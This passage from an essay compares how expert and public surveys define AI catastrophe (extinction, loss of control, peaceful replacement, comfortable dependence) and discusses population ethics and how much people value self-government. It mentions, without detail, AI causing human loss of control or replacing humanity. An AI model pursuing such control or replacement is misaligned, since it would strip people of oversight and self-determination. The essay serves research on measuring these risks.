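Other surveys combine different harms. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about humanity's ruin, defined as extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, but a software failure that emptied bank accounts without hurting anyone could qualify.

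According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts used another definition, counting an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

The table shows which of the test cases each question would include.

| Survey | Painless killing | Peaceful replacement | Comfortable dependence |
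|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Yes | Yes, if AI caused the extinction | Only if the respondent thinks it is as severe as extinction |
| Svenska Dagbladet | Yes | Yes, if AI caused it by 2050 | Probably |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes | No | No |
| Panel of 272 experts | Yes | No | Perhaps, as damage to democracy |

Surveys can easily ask about deaths separately. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's reprint of a Bloomberg article. AI Impacts could similarly ask separate questions about extinction, a loss of control that kills people, and a loss of control that leaves them healthy and content.

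*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares experts' severity ratings for 24 risks with the risks that concerned them most. Over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of it, the category closest to comfortable dependence, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among their top concerns. One explanation in the study is that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. Another is that they rated severity only within their own fields but could choose any risk as a top concern.

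Critics also say that asking about extinction puts the idea in people's heads. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes this complaint about the AI Impacts survey. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

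### Should the public's views count?

*The psychology of population ethics*, a comment on the 2022 paper, asks what philosophers should learn from such studies. It considers whether they should move towards the public's views, on the grounds that a view so many people share is unlikely to be wrong. But the average person seems inconsistent, giving suffering extra weight while also welcoming new people whose lives are merely neutral.

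The average may not describe anyone, though, since these findings come from different groups of people. Even in the study with equally intense experiences, 37% of participants said that 50% or 51% happiness would be enough. Some people may weigh happiness and suffering equally while others give suffering far more weight, and each group could be consistent.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might come to see extinction as uniquely bad if they thought about it more carefully. In both public samples, people who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers on a test were more likely to take that view. This is weak evidence that the view is correct, because people who do well on such tests may differ in many other ways. The views of people devoted to reducing existential risk are also weak evidence, since many of them probably chose that cause because they already thought extinction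 was uniquely bad.

A majority can also be wrong after careful thought. A survey in Aristotle's Athens would probably have found solid support for slavery, including among philosophers.

But people's preferences can matter even if no survey can show that they are correct. In the extension of Bostrom's calculation, the highest risk worth taking depended on *K*, the number of extra years of life that a person would consider as valuable as humanity's continuation. A survey could estimate *K* for the people whose lives are at stake, though not what *K* ought to be. Small changes in wording can alter people's answers, so researchers would need to ask the question in several ways.

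A similar survey could measure how much people value control. It could describe an AI government that was certain to stay kind and ask how many early deaths a year that government would have to prevent before people preferred it to governing themselves. If everything else were equal, someone who counted only deaths and suffering would prefer the AI government even if it prevented just one early death a year.
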